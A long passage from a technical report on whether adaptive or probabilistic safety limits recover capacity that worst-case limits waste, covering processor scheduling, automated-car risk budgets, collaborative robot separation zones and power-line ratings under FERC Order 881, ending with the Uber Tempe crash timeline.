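The table uses a sharper bound from the same paper; the simple formula gives 3.4 percent for Γ = 36.8. If Γ is fractional, one more item is off by part of its worst-case error.

A planner who accepts a 0.57 percent chance of overloading therefore gets about 4 percent more value than one who accepts none. The gain is modest because each weight is uncertain by only 10 percent. The gain also depends on n, the number of uncertain quantities. To keep the risk below 1 percent, Γ has to be roughly 1 + 2.33√n, which is about 105 for 2,000 quantities and 24 for 100. With five quantities, the planner has to protect against all of them. The method therefore suits systems with many small, unrelated uncertainties. A car following another has only a few, such as the road surface and the two vehicles' brakes, and would gain little.

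### Sharing a processor

Computing time raises the same problem. If engineers reserve the worst-case execution time for every program, the processor is idle for much of each cycle. In *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (2007), Steve Vestal of Honeywell proposed a way to use this idle time, now known as mixed-criticality scheduling. He conjectured that engineers arrive at larger time bounds when they need more confidence in them. For an unimportant program, they may use the longest time seen in normal tests. For an important one, they design special tests to provoke long runs, and for the most critical code they may trace its paths and count processor instructions. Vestal therefore gave each program several time bounds, one for each level of assurance.

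For example, two programs might each have to finish once every 10 ms. The critical one normally needs 3 ms but could need 6, and the other needs 6. Reserving the worst case for both takes 12 ms, which does not fit, but in normal operation they need only 9 ms. The scheduler can run the critical program first and, if it has not finished after 3 ms, drop the other one for that cycle. The critical program then has up to 10 ms, more than its worst case. If the lesser program ran first without interruption, the critical one would have only 4 ms left.

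Vestal's test for whether such a schedule works is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ⌈Rᵢ/Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ(Lᵢ),

where the sum covers program i and every program with a higher priority. Rᵢ is the longest time program i can take to finish, Tⱼ is how often program j starts, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Cⱼ(Lᵢ) is the time bound for program j at the assurance level that program i requires. In the example, the critical program is checked against its own 6 ms bound, so R = 6. The test for the lesser program uses the less cautious 3 ms bound for the critical one, so R = 3 + 6 = 9. Both are below 10 ms.

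Dropping the lesser program during an overrun is a later addition to the model. *Enabling Mixed criticality applications for the Versal AI-Engines* (2026) describes the usual form, which has a low-criticality mode based on expected times and a high-criticality mode based on worst-case times. The critical program keeps its full worst-case protection, and only the lesser one has something like a risk budget. If one cycle in 10,000 overruns, the lesser program is skipped 36 times an hour. That might be acceptable for a display but not for a second safety function.

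Vestal tried his method on data from three aircraft systems and calculated how much extra work each processor could take on. For the last column of the table, he also split long but important programs into short slices so they could run at high priority without blocking the others.

| Workload | Processor load, longest measured times | Processor load, reserved times | Extra capacity from new analysis | Extra capacity with slicing as well |
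|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4% | 93% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 80.4% | 2% | 42% |
| 3 | 58.9% | 93.1% | 2% | 59% |

The larger gains needed slicing, but Vestal did not test slicing with conventional analysis, so the figures do not show how much of the gain comes from having several time bounds. He had to guess the bounds for the lower assurance levels because the companies had not collected them, and he calls the results suggestive but not conclusive. The data also give his conjecture little direct support. In the one workload he lists in full, programs at the highest level have reserves 15 to 19 percent above their longest measured times, while most programs at the next level have 26 to 32 percent. But this is not a fair test, because more thorough testing of the critical programs may already have found longer times.

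The idea attracted much research. A contribution to *WMC 2022 Proceedings* (2022) counted 660 related papers in the field's standard survey. The 14th and final edition of that survey, *Mixed Criticality Systems* (Burns and Davis, 2026), extends it to the end of 2025. Adoption has been slower, at least in open-source software. For *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors*, Mignerey, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) read the source code of ten schedulers in four hypervisors. None lets engineers label a program as critical, and none switches modes after an overrun. Engineers have to express importance through fixed partitions, time budgets, caps or priorities. Their survey excludes commercial products such as PikeOS and the QNX Hypervisor, whose code is not public.

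### Time limits with a probability attached

Some engineers would give up the absolute bound for critical programs as well. They look for a probabilistic worst-case execution time, a curve that gives, for each probability, a running time the program exceeds with at most that probability. They do so because, as *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025) explains, static analysis gives safe bounds but is often far too conservative, since caches, pipelines and multiple cores are hard to model accurately.

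The usual method runs the program many times, fits a distribution from extreme value theory to the slowest runs and extends it to rarer ones. Somebody has to decide where the slowest runs begin, and Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, note that no rule exists for the best choice. They prefer to start from an inequality that holds for any distribution of running times X:

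P(X ≥ b) ≤ E(Xᵏ)/bᵏ,

where E is the average and k is any positive number. Suppose a program takes 10 ms in 99 percent of runs and 20 ms in the rest. With k = 1, the formula says that at most 25 percent of runs take 40 ms or longer. With k = 4 the figure falls to 0.45 percent, and with k = 10 to about one in 93,000.

The method works less well for programs with occasional very slow runs, because a few large values dominate the average. For one program in Autoware, an open-source driving system, the formula gave a limit that at most one run in a thousand should exceed, and it was about twice the longest time observed. Toba and colleagues get tighter bounds by replacing Xᵏ with functions that level off for large values. But the inequality guarantees a bound only if the average is correct. They estimate the average from a million runs and extend the results to probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁵,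 and those million runs may include none of the rare slow ones that affect the average most.

*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026), which describes a radar system that detects people's postures, is more cautious. It uses extreme value theory to estimate the time exceeded once in a million frames, basing each estimate on 10,000 frames. The estimates were only 0.4 to 1.3 ms above a simpler limit, the 99.9th percentile plus 5 percent. The paper presents the system's record of meeting deadlines as a finding about the recordings tested, not a proof.

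Takano (2026), in *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher*, went further and refused to give a probability. The program he studied, also from Autoware, locates a car by matching laser scans to a map, and has 100 ms to process each scan. On inputs built to stress it, typical times were as low as 7.7 ms, but the longest was 988 ms. A probabilistic limit is attractive because reserving time for the longest run would far exceed the 100 ms available. However, the extreme value calculation assumed independent runs, and Takano found correlations of up to 0.74 between nearby runs, compared with about 0.03 expected for independent ones. He therefore withheld the one-in-a-billion figure.

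He limited the amount of work instead. His Rust version of the program makes at most 31 passes over 2,000 points and compares each point with at most 64 neighbours, so it never makes more than 3,968,000 comparisons. This is again a worst-case bound, though in a recording of one vehicle on one route, no point had more than 10 neighbours. The bound covers only the amount of work, so engineers would still need to prove how long each step can take on their own hardware.

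### Rare events and common causes

An injury budget is useful only if engineers can tell whether a car meets it, and testing cannot easily confirm very low failure rates. To show with 95 percent confidence that incident B happens less than 4 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, a fleet would have to drive 75 million hours without a single occurrence. With 10,000 cars each driving an hour a day, that would take about 20 years.

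Budgets make part of this problem easier. With the same fleet, engineers could check in ten months that incident A stays below 10⁻⁶ per hour, provided that no A occurs. They then need only the share of such incidents that cause severe injury, and Warg and colleagues note that national accident databases hold much of the relevant data. That share has to be accurate, because if it is 10 percent instead of 5, A alone uses the entire budget. This method doesn't help with B, because B is both rare and always severe.

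Fixed limits also rely on estimates of rare events, though less openly. An engineer who sizes a stopping distance for snow but not ice is judging that ice is rare enough to ignore. That judgement can be rough, but a system that has used 90 percent of its risk budget has little room for error in its estimates.

Risk budgets can also be wrong when failures aren't independent, though some are affected much more than others. Warg and colleagues' rule adds average frequencies, which gives the correct total even when incidents have a common cause. If fog makes both A and B more likely, the total is still the sum of the two. Warg and colleagues also hope to combine several moderately reliable sensing systems into one very reliable system, but multiplying their failure probabilities is valid only if they fail independently. Three detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 would, if independent,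 all miss the same pedestrian once in a billion encounters. If glare blinds all three once in 100,000 encounters, they all miss 10,000 times as often.

Bertsimas and Sim's bound has the same weakness. If the 200 weights are wrong because of one faulty scale, they may all be off in the same direction, and the chance of overloading can be close to 50 percent instead of 0.57 percent. Engineers can give a known common cause its own entry in the budget, as they could for glare. The only protection against causes they have not thought of is a larger margin, which uses up some of the capacity the budget was meant to recover.

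### Who bears the risk

A total can also hide harm that falls mostly on a few people. Suppose a fleet has a limit of 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour. It spends 1 percent of its time on icy roads, where it causes 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe injuries per hour, and the rest on clear roads, where it causes 5 × 10⁻⁸. The fleet's average is just under the limit. But in a mountain village where cars spend a fifth of their time on ice, the rate is about ten times the limit.

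Warg and colleagues partly answer this. They require the safety argument to hold everywhere the car is allowed to operate, no matter when or how people use it. Read strictly, this requirement prevents safe driving elsewhere from offsetting the danger in the village. It also removes much of the freedom to trade risk between situations, which was the original attraction of a budget.

Warg and colleagues raise a harder case themselves. If a car's designers find children more difficult to avoid than adults, they could meet the limit on deaths with a design in which every victim is a child. Warg and colleagues say that hardly anyone would accept this. A separate limit for children would prevent it, but the car must be able to recognise the group the limit protects. They give the example of pedestrians with haemophilia, who are at greater risk from any collision but look the same to a camera as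 everyone else. Designers could protect them only by making the car drive more carefully around all pedestrians. Each further limit, for a group or a place, also brings the method closer to setting a separate limit for every situation.

Some people will object to any budget for deaths, because it seems to give manufacturers permission to kill. With a limit of 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour, 100,000 cars driving 400 hours a year each could severely injure four people a year and still count as safe. Warg and colleagues reply that existing standards also accept such harm, but implicitly. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, confirm that ISO 26262 does not state the acceptable risk behind its integrity levels. This mattered less for driver assistance, because a human driver could overrule the system and served as the standard of comparison. Salem and colleagues also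 cite the transportation researcher Noah Goodall's argument that weighing risks always leads to a recommended action, whereas fixed rules may conflict and leave the car without one.

Neither group says how large the risk budget should be. Warg and colleagues expect society and customers to set an upper limit on acceptable harm, and Salem and colleagues leave it to society to negotiate. Until someone sets a limit, engineers can use a budget to compare two designs, but not to show that either is safe enough.

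## How much efficiency worst-case limits cost in robot cells and power grids

Every alternative to fixed limits takes extra engineering, which is justified only if the fixed limits waste a lot of capacity. Simulations and measurements from equipment in normal use are both available for robots that share a factory floor with people and for overhead power lines.

### The distance a robot has to keep

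Many factory robots now work without a fence. A laser scanner measures how close people are, and the robot slows as someone approaches and stops if they come too close. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets out how to calculate the distance at which the robot must stop.

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, use a simple version of the calculation. They call the area in which a person's presence stops the robot the protective field, and its radius R has to satisfy

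R ≥ v·t + w(t + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C.

The robot moves at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a. The first term is the distance it covers before it starts to brake. The second is how far a person can walk towards it before it stops, at a speed w that the standard ISO 13855 sets at 1.6 m/s. The third is the robot's braking distance. C allows for scanner errors and for a person's arm reaching into the field before the scanner detects it.

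Suppose the robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², and C is 0.3 m. The table gives the field for two robot speeds.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Person's walk towards the robot | 0.72 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.13 m | 0.50 m |
| Allowance C | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Protective field | 1.35 m | 2.32 m |

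About half of each distance allows for the person walking toward the robot. The formula assumes that anyone near the cell might walk straight at the robot, even someone standing at a bench with their back to the robot. If engineers could be sure the person would stay put, the fields would shrink to 0.63 m and 1.20 m.

The specification lets engineers use either a constant worst-case value or the current value for the speed of the person or robot (Scalera, Giusti and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing fluency and productivity in human-robot collaboration through online scaling*). A conventional cell uses constants, so the field stays the same size even when the robot is moving slowly.

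### Why a medium-sized field can be best

Even the smallest field the formula allows can reduce efficiency, because a small field is safe only if the robot moves slowly or brakes hard. Heavy robots often cannot brake harder without overloading their drives or the workpiece. A large field lets the robot move fast, but it may extend into an aisle, where everyone who walks past stops the robot.

Bajrami and colleagues compare fields by the production time that each one loses:

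lost time = (cost of a stop × number of stops) + (cost of slow running × (1 − v/v_nom)),

where v is the highest speed that the field allows and v_nom is the robot's normal speed. Suppose the normal speed is 2 m/s, each stop costs 10 seconds, and every 10 percent cut in speed costs two minutes of production an hour. On an ordinary day, people stop the robot 6 times an hour with the smallest field below, 18 times with the medium one and 60 times with the largest.

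| Field | Top speed | Lost to slow running | Lost to stops | Total per hour | Total with a quarter of the foot traffic | Total with three times the foot traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 m | 1 m/s | 10 min | 1 min | 11 min | 10.3 min | 13 min |
| 1.80 m | 1.5 m/s | 5 min | 3 min | 8 min | 5.8 min | 14 min |
| 2.32 m | 2 m/s | none | 10 min | 10 min | 2.5 min | 30 min |

The medium field is best on an ordinary day, the largest on a quiet floor and the smallest on a very busy one. All three satisfy the safety formula, so a factory could gain several minutes an hour just by choosing a different fixed limit, but nobody knows how many people will walk past a cell until it is running.

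### Large gains in the laboratory

Scalera and colleagues instead resize the safety zones while the robot moves. They surround each part of a robot arm with a zone and stop the arm if a zone touches the person. They compared three ways of setting the zones' size.

The static method always assumes the longest stopping time, 0.40 seconds, which gives a zone with a radius of 1.583 m. The arm can reach only 0.855 m, so it can never move while somebody is within its reach. A second method uses the shortest of ten possible stopping times that the motors can achieve from the arm's current position and speed. A third method calculates the shortest achievable stopping time directly and counts only the arm's movement towards the person. In simulation, this stopping time averaged 0.104 seconds, and the zones averaged about 0.3 m.

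| Test | Static zones | Ten stopping times | Calculated stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 simulations of a 10-second task (average) | 29.21 s | 13.08 s | 12.05 s |
| One laboratory run of a 30-second task | 96.31 s | 51.45 s | 37.80 s |

Bajrami and colleagues report that in the laboratory run, the task took 60.8 percent less time with the calculated stopping time than with static zones, and 26.5 percent less than with the other dynamic method. In the simulations, the saving was similar compared with static zones, at 59 percent, but only 8 percent compared with the other dynamic method. Most of the benefit therefore came from abandoning the static zone, and the more sophisticated calculation added little on average.

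Two years later the group repeated the comparison with 27 volunteers in *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics* (Scalera, Lozer and colleagues, 2024). The volunteers walked along lines taped to the floor while the arm worked, and tried the methods in random order without knowing which was running. Compared with static zones, the calculated stopping time cut the task time by 60.7 percent, and trying ten stopping times cut it by 53.0 percent. Task times for the two dynamic methods differed by 16.5 percent on this path and by 17.3 percent on another that circled the robot's table.

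All three methods assume that the person may walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, so the gain comes entirely from better information about the robot. Engineers know a robot's motors and mass far better than a worker's intentions. The result therefore supports assessing the machine's own capabilities, the part of dynamic risk management that its developers also trust most.

The laboratory tests show that dynamic zones can save a lot of time when people keep walking up to a robot. In the simulations, a person circled the arm every ten seconds, and static zones kept the robot idle 61 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for calculated dynamic zones. Few factory workers do this. If dynamic zones always reduced the idle share in the same proportion, they would save about 18 percent of the task time in a cell where static zones kept the robot idle 20 percent of the time, and about 9 percent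 where the idle share was 10 percent.

The laboratory system also followed people with a depth camera and skeleton-tracking software. A factory that relied on this equipment to prevent injuries would have to show that it met the integrity level required for the safety function. A more cautious margin for tracking errors would enlarge the zones and reduce the gain.

### A replay from a soldering station

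At a factory in Pohang, South Korea, a two-armed robot inserts cables into electric motors and solders them. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the robot made 108 motors in just over five hours. The robot had no fence around it, and workers came up to it to load parts and collect finished motors.

A laser sensor scans the surroundings, and a neural network estimates which parts of the space people or objects occupy. The robot stops if it detects anything in its working area. If somebody is only in the surrounding zone, which extends 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table, the robot slows to 70 percent of its normal speed.

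To measure how much these interruptions slow the robot, Kim and colleagues recorded the sensor data and the robot's movements while it made ten motors. They replayed the recordings on a computer under several safety rules. The percentages in the table are theirs, and the last two columns apply them to the robot's normal 159 seconds per motor.

| Safety rule | Extra production time | Time per motor | Motors in 8 hours |
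|---|---|---|---|
| No stops or slowing | none | 159 s | 181 |
| Learned monitor, fixed zones | 9% | 173 s | 166 |
| Learned monitor, stop zones that grow with the robot's speed | 11% | 176 s | 163 |
| Stop if the sensor detects anything within 0.2 m of the table | 23% | 196 s | 147 |

The learned monitor with fixed zones would therefore allow about 13 percent more motors a day than the conservative stop rule. Because every rule was tested on the same recordings, differences between shifts or workers cannot explain the result. But ten motors are less than half an hour of work, and the people in a recording cannot react when the robot behaves differently. A worker who sees the robot stop might, for example, step back sooner or wait for it to finish.

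The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of conservatism from that of poor sensing. Kim and colleagues tried simple distance rules during development and found that they produced many false alarms in the cluttered cell. Some of the 23 percent may therefore come from stops when nobody was near, which better sensing could prevent without changing the safety distance.

More importantly, the rules do not give the same protection. The conservative rule keeps people away from a moving robot, while the learned monitor lets the robot keep moving slowly beside them, on the grounds that a collision would be gentle. Kim and colleagues calculate a collision energy of up to 0.295 joules at the reduced speed, which is below the limits they use for the hands, arms and chest but 2.7 times the limit for the face. They consider a blow to the face unlikely because the robot works below head height. Protecting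 the face as well would require slowing the robot to about 43 percent of its normal speed instead of 70 percent, which would presumably increase the 9 percent.

All the researchers work for Neuromeka, which makes the robot, and they describe the monitor as a research prototype without safety certification. The replay is good evidence that the choice of rule matters at this station, but it does not show how much production a certified monitor would recover.

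A gain at one station may also add little to a factory's output. Kim and colleagues estimate that each motor takes about 3,050 seconds in total to produce. The learned monitor saves 22 seconds at the soldering station, or 0.7 percent of that time. The saving would increase output by 13 percent only if soldering were the bottleneck.

### Two working cells

Bajrami and colleagues tested their method in working cells at two companies. They installed a camera in each cell for several shifts, tracked where people walked, and used software to distinguish those working at the cell from those passing by. They then replayed the recorded movements against each field that satisfied the safety formula, counted the stops it would have caused, and recommended the one that would have lost the least time.

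People spent most of their time in a small area in front of the workpiece and rarely entered large parts of the existing field. The method still allows for those rare entries, because every field it considers is large enough to stop the robot for a person walking at 1.6 m/s. A safety engineer reviews the recommendation, and the cell then runs with a new fixed field. The camera does not control the robot, so a tracking error can make the field less productive but not dangerous, which the companies required before they would allow the trial.

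The group gives distances for only one cell, where the field shrank from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, a reduction they put at about 17 percent. Productivity rose by an average of 9 percent across the two cells. With the reaction time and braking rate assumed in the earlier example, the smaller field would lower the robot's top speed from 1.44 to 1.10 m/s. Either fewer stops saved more time than slower movement lost, or the original field was larger than the formula required. The published results do not show which explanation is correct.

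The next table compares all the robot studies by the reduction in time per task relative to each study's conventional rule.

| Evidence | Reduction in time per task |
|---|---|
| Simulated arm, 100 runs | 59% |
| Laboratory arm, one run | 61% |
| Laboratory arm, 27 volunteers | 61% |
| Soldering station, replay of ten motors | 11% |
| Two working cells | about 8% |

Bajrami and colleagues think their gain is smaller because they change the field once and leave the robot's controller alone, while the laboratory method resizes the zones continuously. Two other differences probably matter. The working cells already had a warning field, in which the robot slows gradually before it has to stop, so they wasted less time than the static zones in the laboratory. Most people in a factory also have no reason to walk into a robot's workspace repeatedly.

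For a company deciding whether to change an existing cell, the 9 percent rise is the most relevant figure but the least certain. The group could not publish its full data because of confidentiality agreements, and it describes the results as indicative. The figure comes from two cells, with no reported comparison cells, so a change in products or staff could account for part of the rise.

The group could not recruit any more companies. Managers worried about data protection, and even the two participants were reluctant to alter a cell that had passed its safety acceptance, because any change required a new risk assessment. A survey of German robot integrators found similar reluctance. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that a gain of this size alone is not enough to persuade a company, and suggest choosing the field before a cell goes into service.

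### The heat balance of a power line

Heat usually limits how much current an overhead power line can carry. Current warms the wire, making it expand and sag, possibly far enough to cause a short circuit with something on the ground. A hot wire can also lose strength permanently. The line's rating is the largest current that the operator may send through it.

Tsuchida (2026), in *Ambient-Adjusted Ratings and Dynamic Line Ratings*, describes the main types of line rating. A static rating is based on hot air and little wind, which cool the line poorly, and stays fixed for a season or a year. An ambient-adjusted rating changes with the forecast air temperature and usually accounts for the lack of sunshine at night, but it is still based on a fixed wind. A dynamic rating also uses wind speed and direction, often from sensors on or near the line, and may change every 5 to 15 minutes.

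All of these ratings follow from the same heat balance. A current I in a wire with resistance R produces heat at a rate I²R, and the sun adds more. The wire loses heat to the air and by radiation. Its temperature is steady when

I²R + solar heating = cooling.

If the engineer calculates the cooling for a wire at its highest permitted temperature, the rating is

I = √((cooling − solar heating)/R).

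Suppose a metre of wire has a resistance of 0.00008 ohms. On a hot, still day, it loses 65 watts at its highest permitted temperature and gains 15 watts from the sun, which leaves 50 watts of net cooling and gives a rating of 791 amperes. If cooler air or more wind raises the net cooling to 72 watts, the rating becomes 949 amperes. Net cooling rises by 44 percent but the rating rises by only 20 percent, because the heat produced in the wire is proportional to the square of the current (1.2² = 1.44). On an equally hot, still night, the rating would be 901 amperes because the wire would gain no heat from the sun.

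Air temperature alone can account for a change of this size. A wire loses heat roughly in proportion to how much hotter it is than the air. A wire at 90 °C is 50 degrees hotter than air at 40 °C and 72 degrees hotter than air at 18 °C. The cooler night air therefore allows 20 percent more current, or a little under 1 percent per degree. Tsuchida gives a similar rule of thumb of about 1 percent per degree in a light wind of 0.6 m/s.

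Ambient-adjusted ratings are a very simple kind of adaptation. Great River Energy, a utility in Minnesota, uses a table with a rating for every five degrees of temperature. An engineer can check each entry in advance, and air temperature is much easier to measure than the grip of a road or the intentions of a pedestrian.

### US Order 881

In December 2021 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between US states, issued Order 881. The order requires transmission companies to replace static ratings with ambient-adjusted ones for near-term operations. Companies must recalculate the ratings at least hourly, use up-to-date temperature forecasts and account for the lack of sunshine at night. Fernandez (2025), in *FERC Order 881 Markets Implementation Update and Extension Request*, explains that the hourly ratings cover the next ten days. Beyond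 that, companies use at least four seasonal ratings a year. The order exempts lines whose capacity does not depend on air temperature or sunshine, such as those limited by voltage or grid stability.

PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, adopted the new ratings on March 4, 2026, and says it was the first grid operator to do so. FERC (2026) accepted that date in an order later that month. PJM's ratings now change every hour with the temperature forecasts for 47 regions.

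Other operators have taken longer. FERC's original deadline was July 2025, but it has granted many extensions. In March 2026 Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that the Southwest Power Pool planned to start in September, and the New England and California operators in December. The Midcontinent and New York operators did not expect to comply fully until the end of 2028. Ross (2026) reports in *Looking Beyond Worst-Case Scenarios* that operators wanted more time to adapt their electricity markets. Although the physics is simple, every system that schedules or prices electricity has to handle limits that change hourly.

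The capacity gain PJM should expect is unclear. Ross writes that PJM anticipates an increase of 15 to 40 percent, but Utility Dive attributes the same range to Ampacimon, a company that sells line-rating technology. PJM's announcement cites researchers for the US Department of Energy, who found that cold and windy weather can add 10 to 40 percent. An ambient-adjusted rating does not account for wind, so it can capture only part of that increase.

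Tsuchida's estimates are lower. He expects ambient-adjusted ratings to add 5 to 15 percent to static ratings, and dynamic ratings to add 10 to 40 percent or more. He wrote his paper for ACORE, a renewable energy association, with information from three vendors, including Ampacimon. Even a paper with this background gives only 5 to 15 percent, so the vendor's 15 to 40 percent is best treated as a claim that needs testing.

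PJM's gain may be smaller still, because the usual estimates compare the new ratings with static ones, which assume the hottest day of the year in every hour. PJM had already been adjusting its ratings for years, both for temperature and for day and night, and the change made those adjustments more precise.

### What measurements on power lines show

Great River Energy has fitted ten of its lines with sensors from Heimdall Power. Tsuchida compares one line's average ratings from July 2024 to July 2025 with the seasonal ratings the utility used before.

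| Season | Ambient-adjusted rating | Dynamic rating |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | 20.1% higher | 50.5% higher |
| Winter | 8.8% lower | 22.5% higher |

In summer the seasonal rating wasted a lot of capacity. In winter it was higher than the ambient-adjusted rating, because the air was generally warmer than the utility's engineers had assumed. Static ratings can therefore be too high as well as too low. On average, winter wind cooled this line enough to offset the warmer air, but only the dynamic rating accounted for wind.

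The Great River Energy figures come from one line, which cannot represent a whole grid, and the utility had put the sensors on its most congested lines. The Pennsylvania utility PPL ran a pilot on three lines, and Ross cites Idaho National Laboratory figures showing that dynamic ratings there were 17 percent higher than equivalent ambient-adjusted ratings. On the Great River line, the difference was 25 percent in summer and 34 percent in winter. Although three lines are still very few, the PPL figure is probably the better guide because it covers more lines and comes from a national laboratory.

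These percentages describe how much current a line could carry, and extra capacity saves money only when the line is full. If a full line prevents cheap electricity from reaching customers, the operator has to run a more expensive power station closer to them, and the extra expense is called the congestion cost. Suppose a line can carry 500 megawatts, and electricity costs $20 per megawatt-hour at one end and $50 at the other. A rating 20 percent higher lets another 100 megawatts through and saves $3,000 an hour, or $1.5 million a year if the line is full for 500 hours.

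PPL's results varied widely between lines. Tsuchida reports that dynamic ratings reduced congestion costs by nearly $60 million a year on one line and by $2 million over the winter on another, while the equipment cost less than $1 million. Ross gives $64 million for one line, probably the first of these. Even the smaller saving would pay for the equipment. But congestion costs also depend on fuel prices, demand and which other lines are out of service, so the sensors PPL installed may not account for the whole reduction.

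Many lines have capacity to spare even when demand is high. Ross cites Stanford University research which found that utilities on the western North American grid used only 18 to 52 percent of their transmission capacity during the 90 busiest hours of the year, with most using about 30 percent. Some of the rest is a deliberate reserve in case another line fails. Weather-based ratings don't change that worst-case assumption.

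In a 2014 study for the Department of Energy, the Texas utility Oncor estimated that 5 percent more line capacity would relieve up to 60 percent of congestion and that 10 percent would relieve most of it. If this is right, ambient-adjusted ratings could provide much of the financial benefit without wind sensors, and dynamic ratings would be worth installing mainly on lines that remain congested. In February 2022 FERC opened an inquiry into whether to require dynamic ratings, and in June 2024 it gave advance notice of a possible rule, but it has not made a final decision.

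### Trials that would settle the size of the gain

The best evidence would come from before-and-after trials that report both throughput and incidents for the same equipment and period. Measuring throughput alone does not show whether a limit was wasting capacity or preventing accidents.

In a robot cell, engineers could switch between the old and new protective fields each week in random order, so that changes in products and staff affected both equally. If weekly output normally varies by about 5 percent, ten weeks with each field would measure the difference with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. A true gain of 9 percent would be easy to detect.

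Safety would be much harder to measure because injuries are rare. If 100 cells ran for a year without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as one injury per cell every 33 years, at 95 percent confidence. So the trial would also have to record more frequent events, such as how often someone came closer to a moving robot than the formula allows, and how fast the robot was moving at the time. These events are useful only if they predict injuries, and companies would have to pool their records to check whether they do.

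Grid operators could do much of this without a new experiment. For each hour, they could calculate the rating the old rule would have given and compare it with the actual current. The electricity carried above the old rating is the capacity the new rule actually provided, and market prices show what it was worth. On lines with sensors, operators could also list every hour in which the wire exceeded its permitted temperature or sagged too low. Order 881 already requires companies to keep their ratings for five years, and by December 2026 PJM had nine months of hourly ratings, including a full summer.

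## Whether adaptation makes systems more or less dangerous

An adaptive machine can use capacity that fixed limits waste, but it may misjudge its situation. Fixed limits can also be dangerous, because workers switch off safeguards that get in their way, designers limit brakes that react to false alarms, and conditions are sometimes worse than the assumed worst case. Whether adaptation adds danger depends on how often each approach fails and how much harm those failures do.

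### Mistaking snow for a dry road

Consider again the car that keeps a 25 m gap on dry roads and 100 m on snow. Suppose that 5 percent of its driving hours are snowy, and that in one of every 10,000 snowy hours its software reports a dry road. The gap is then too short for

0.05 × 0.0001 = 5 × 10⁻⁶

of all hours, or one hour in 200,000. A car with a fixed 100 m gap never makes this mistake.

Level 3 of IEC 61508 allows fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for a function in constant use. The adaptive car's figure is 50 times as large, but it measures the share of time the car is unsafe, not failures per hour. The two can be compared directly only if each misreading lasts about an hour. If each lasts six minutes, the same amount of unsafe time requires ten times as many failures, which is 500 times the limit. If each lasts ten hours because a sensor stays dirty, the rate is five times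 the limit.

The comparison also counts every misreading as a dangerous failure, even if nobody gets hurt. IEC 61508 counts this way because engineers already consider how often a failure leads to harm when they choose the safety integrity level. A risk budget would count only collisions. A short gap causes a collision only if the vehicle ahead stops suddenly while the gap is short. If sudden stops happen once in 100 hours, the car has 5 × 10⁻⁸ such collisions per hour, which is half of 10⁻⁷. If they happen once in 20 hours, it has 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. This assumes that misreadings and sudden stops are unrelated, which is doubtful because a surface that the software misreads may also surprise the driver ahead.

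The fixed 100 m gap is also too short on ice, where the car needs about 250 m to stop from 20 m/s. If one hour in 1,000 is icy, the fixed rule is unsafe for 10⁻³ of all hours, 200 times the adaptive car's unsafe share on snow. An adaptive car that recognised ice nine times out of ten, and kept a 250 m gap when it did, would be unsafe on ice for only 10⁻⁴ of all hours. But its remaining errors could be worse. If it mistook ice for a dry road and kept a 25 m gap, it would hit a stationary obstacle at 19 m/s, compared with 15.5 m/s for the car with the fixed gap.

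### Moving from one limit to another

Even a car that always identifies the road correctly is briefly unsafe when the road changes. Suppose it is 25 m behind another car, both at 20 m/s, when they drive from a dry road onto snow. It detects the snow at once and brakes at 2 m/s², the most that snow allows, while the other car keeps its speed. After t seconds the car needs (20 − 2t)²/4 metres to stop, and the gap has grown to 25 + t² metres. The gap is long enough when

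(20 − 2t)²/4 = 25 + t²,

which gives t = 3.75 seconds. If the car meets a change like this once in every ten hours of driving, it spends about 10⁻⁴ of its time with too short a gap, roughly 20 times as much as it does because of misreadings. A stale reading makes this worse. If the software updates the road type only every 5 seconds, the unsafe period can last almost 9 seconds.

A designer can avoid most of this by lengthening the gap before the snow begins, for instance whenever the air is near freezing. Shortening the gap again does not have the same problem, because a car that keeps 100 m for a while after the road dries only reduces road capacity.

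On a road with patches of snow, the car might widen and narrow its gap every few seconds, braking each time. Repeated switching can also make software lose information. In March 2018 an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The table follows the timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

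| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |

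Each time the software reclassified the woman, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept discarding the evidence that she was crossing the road. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, but it assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the earlier positions.

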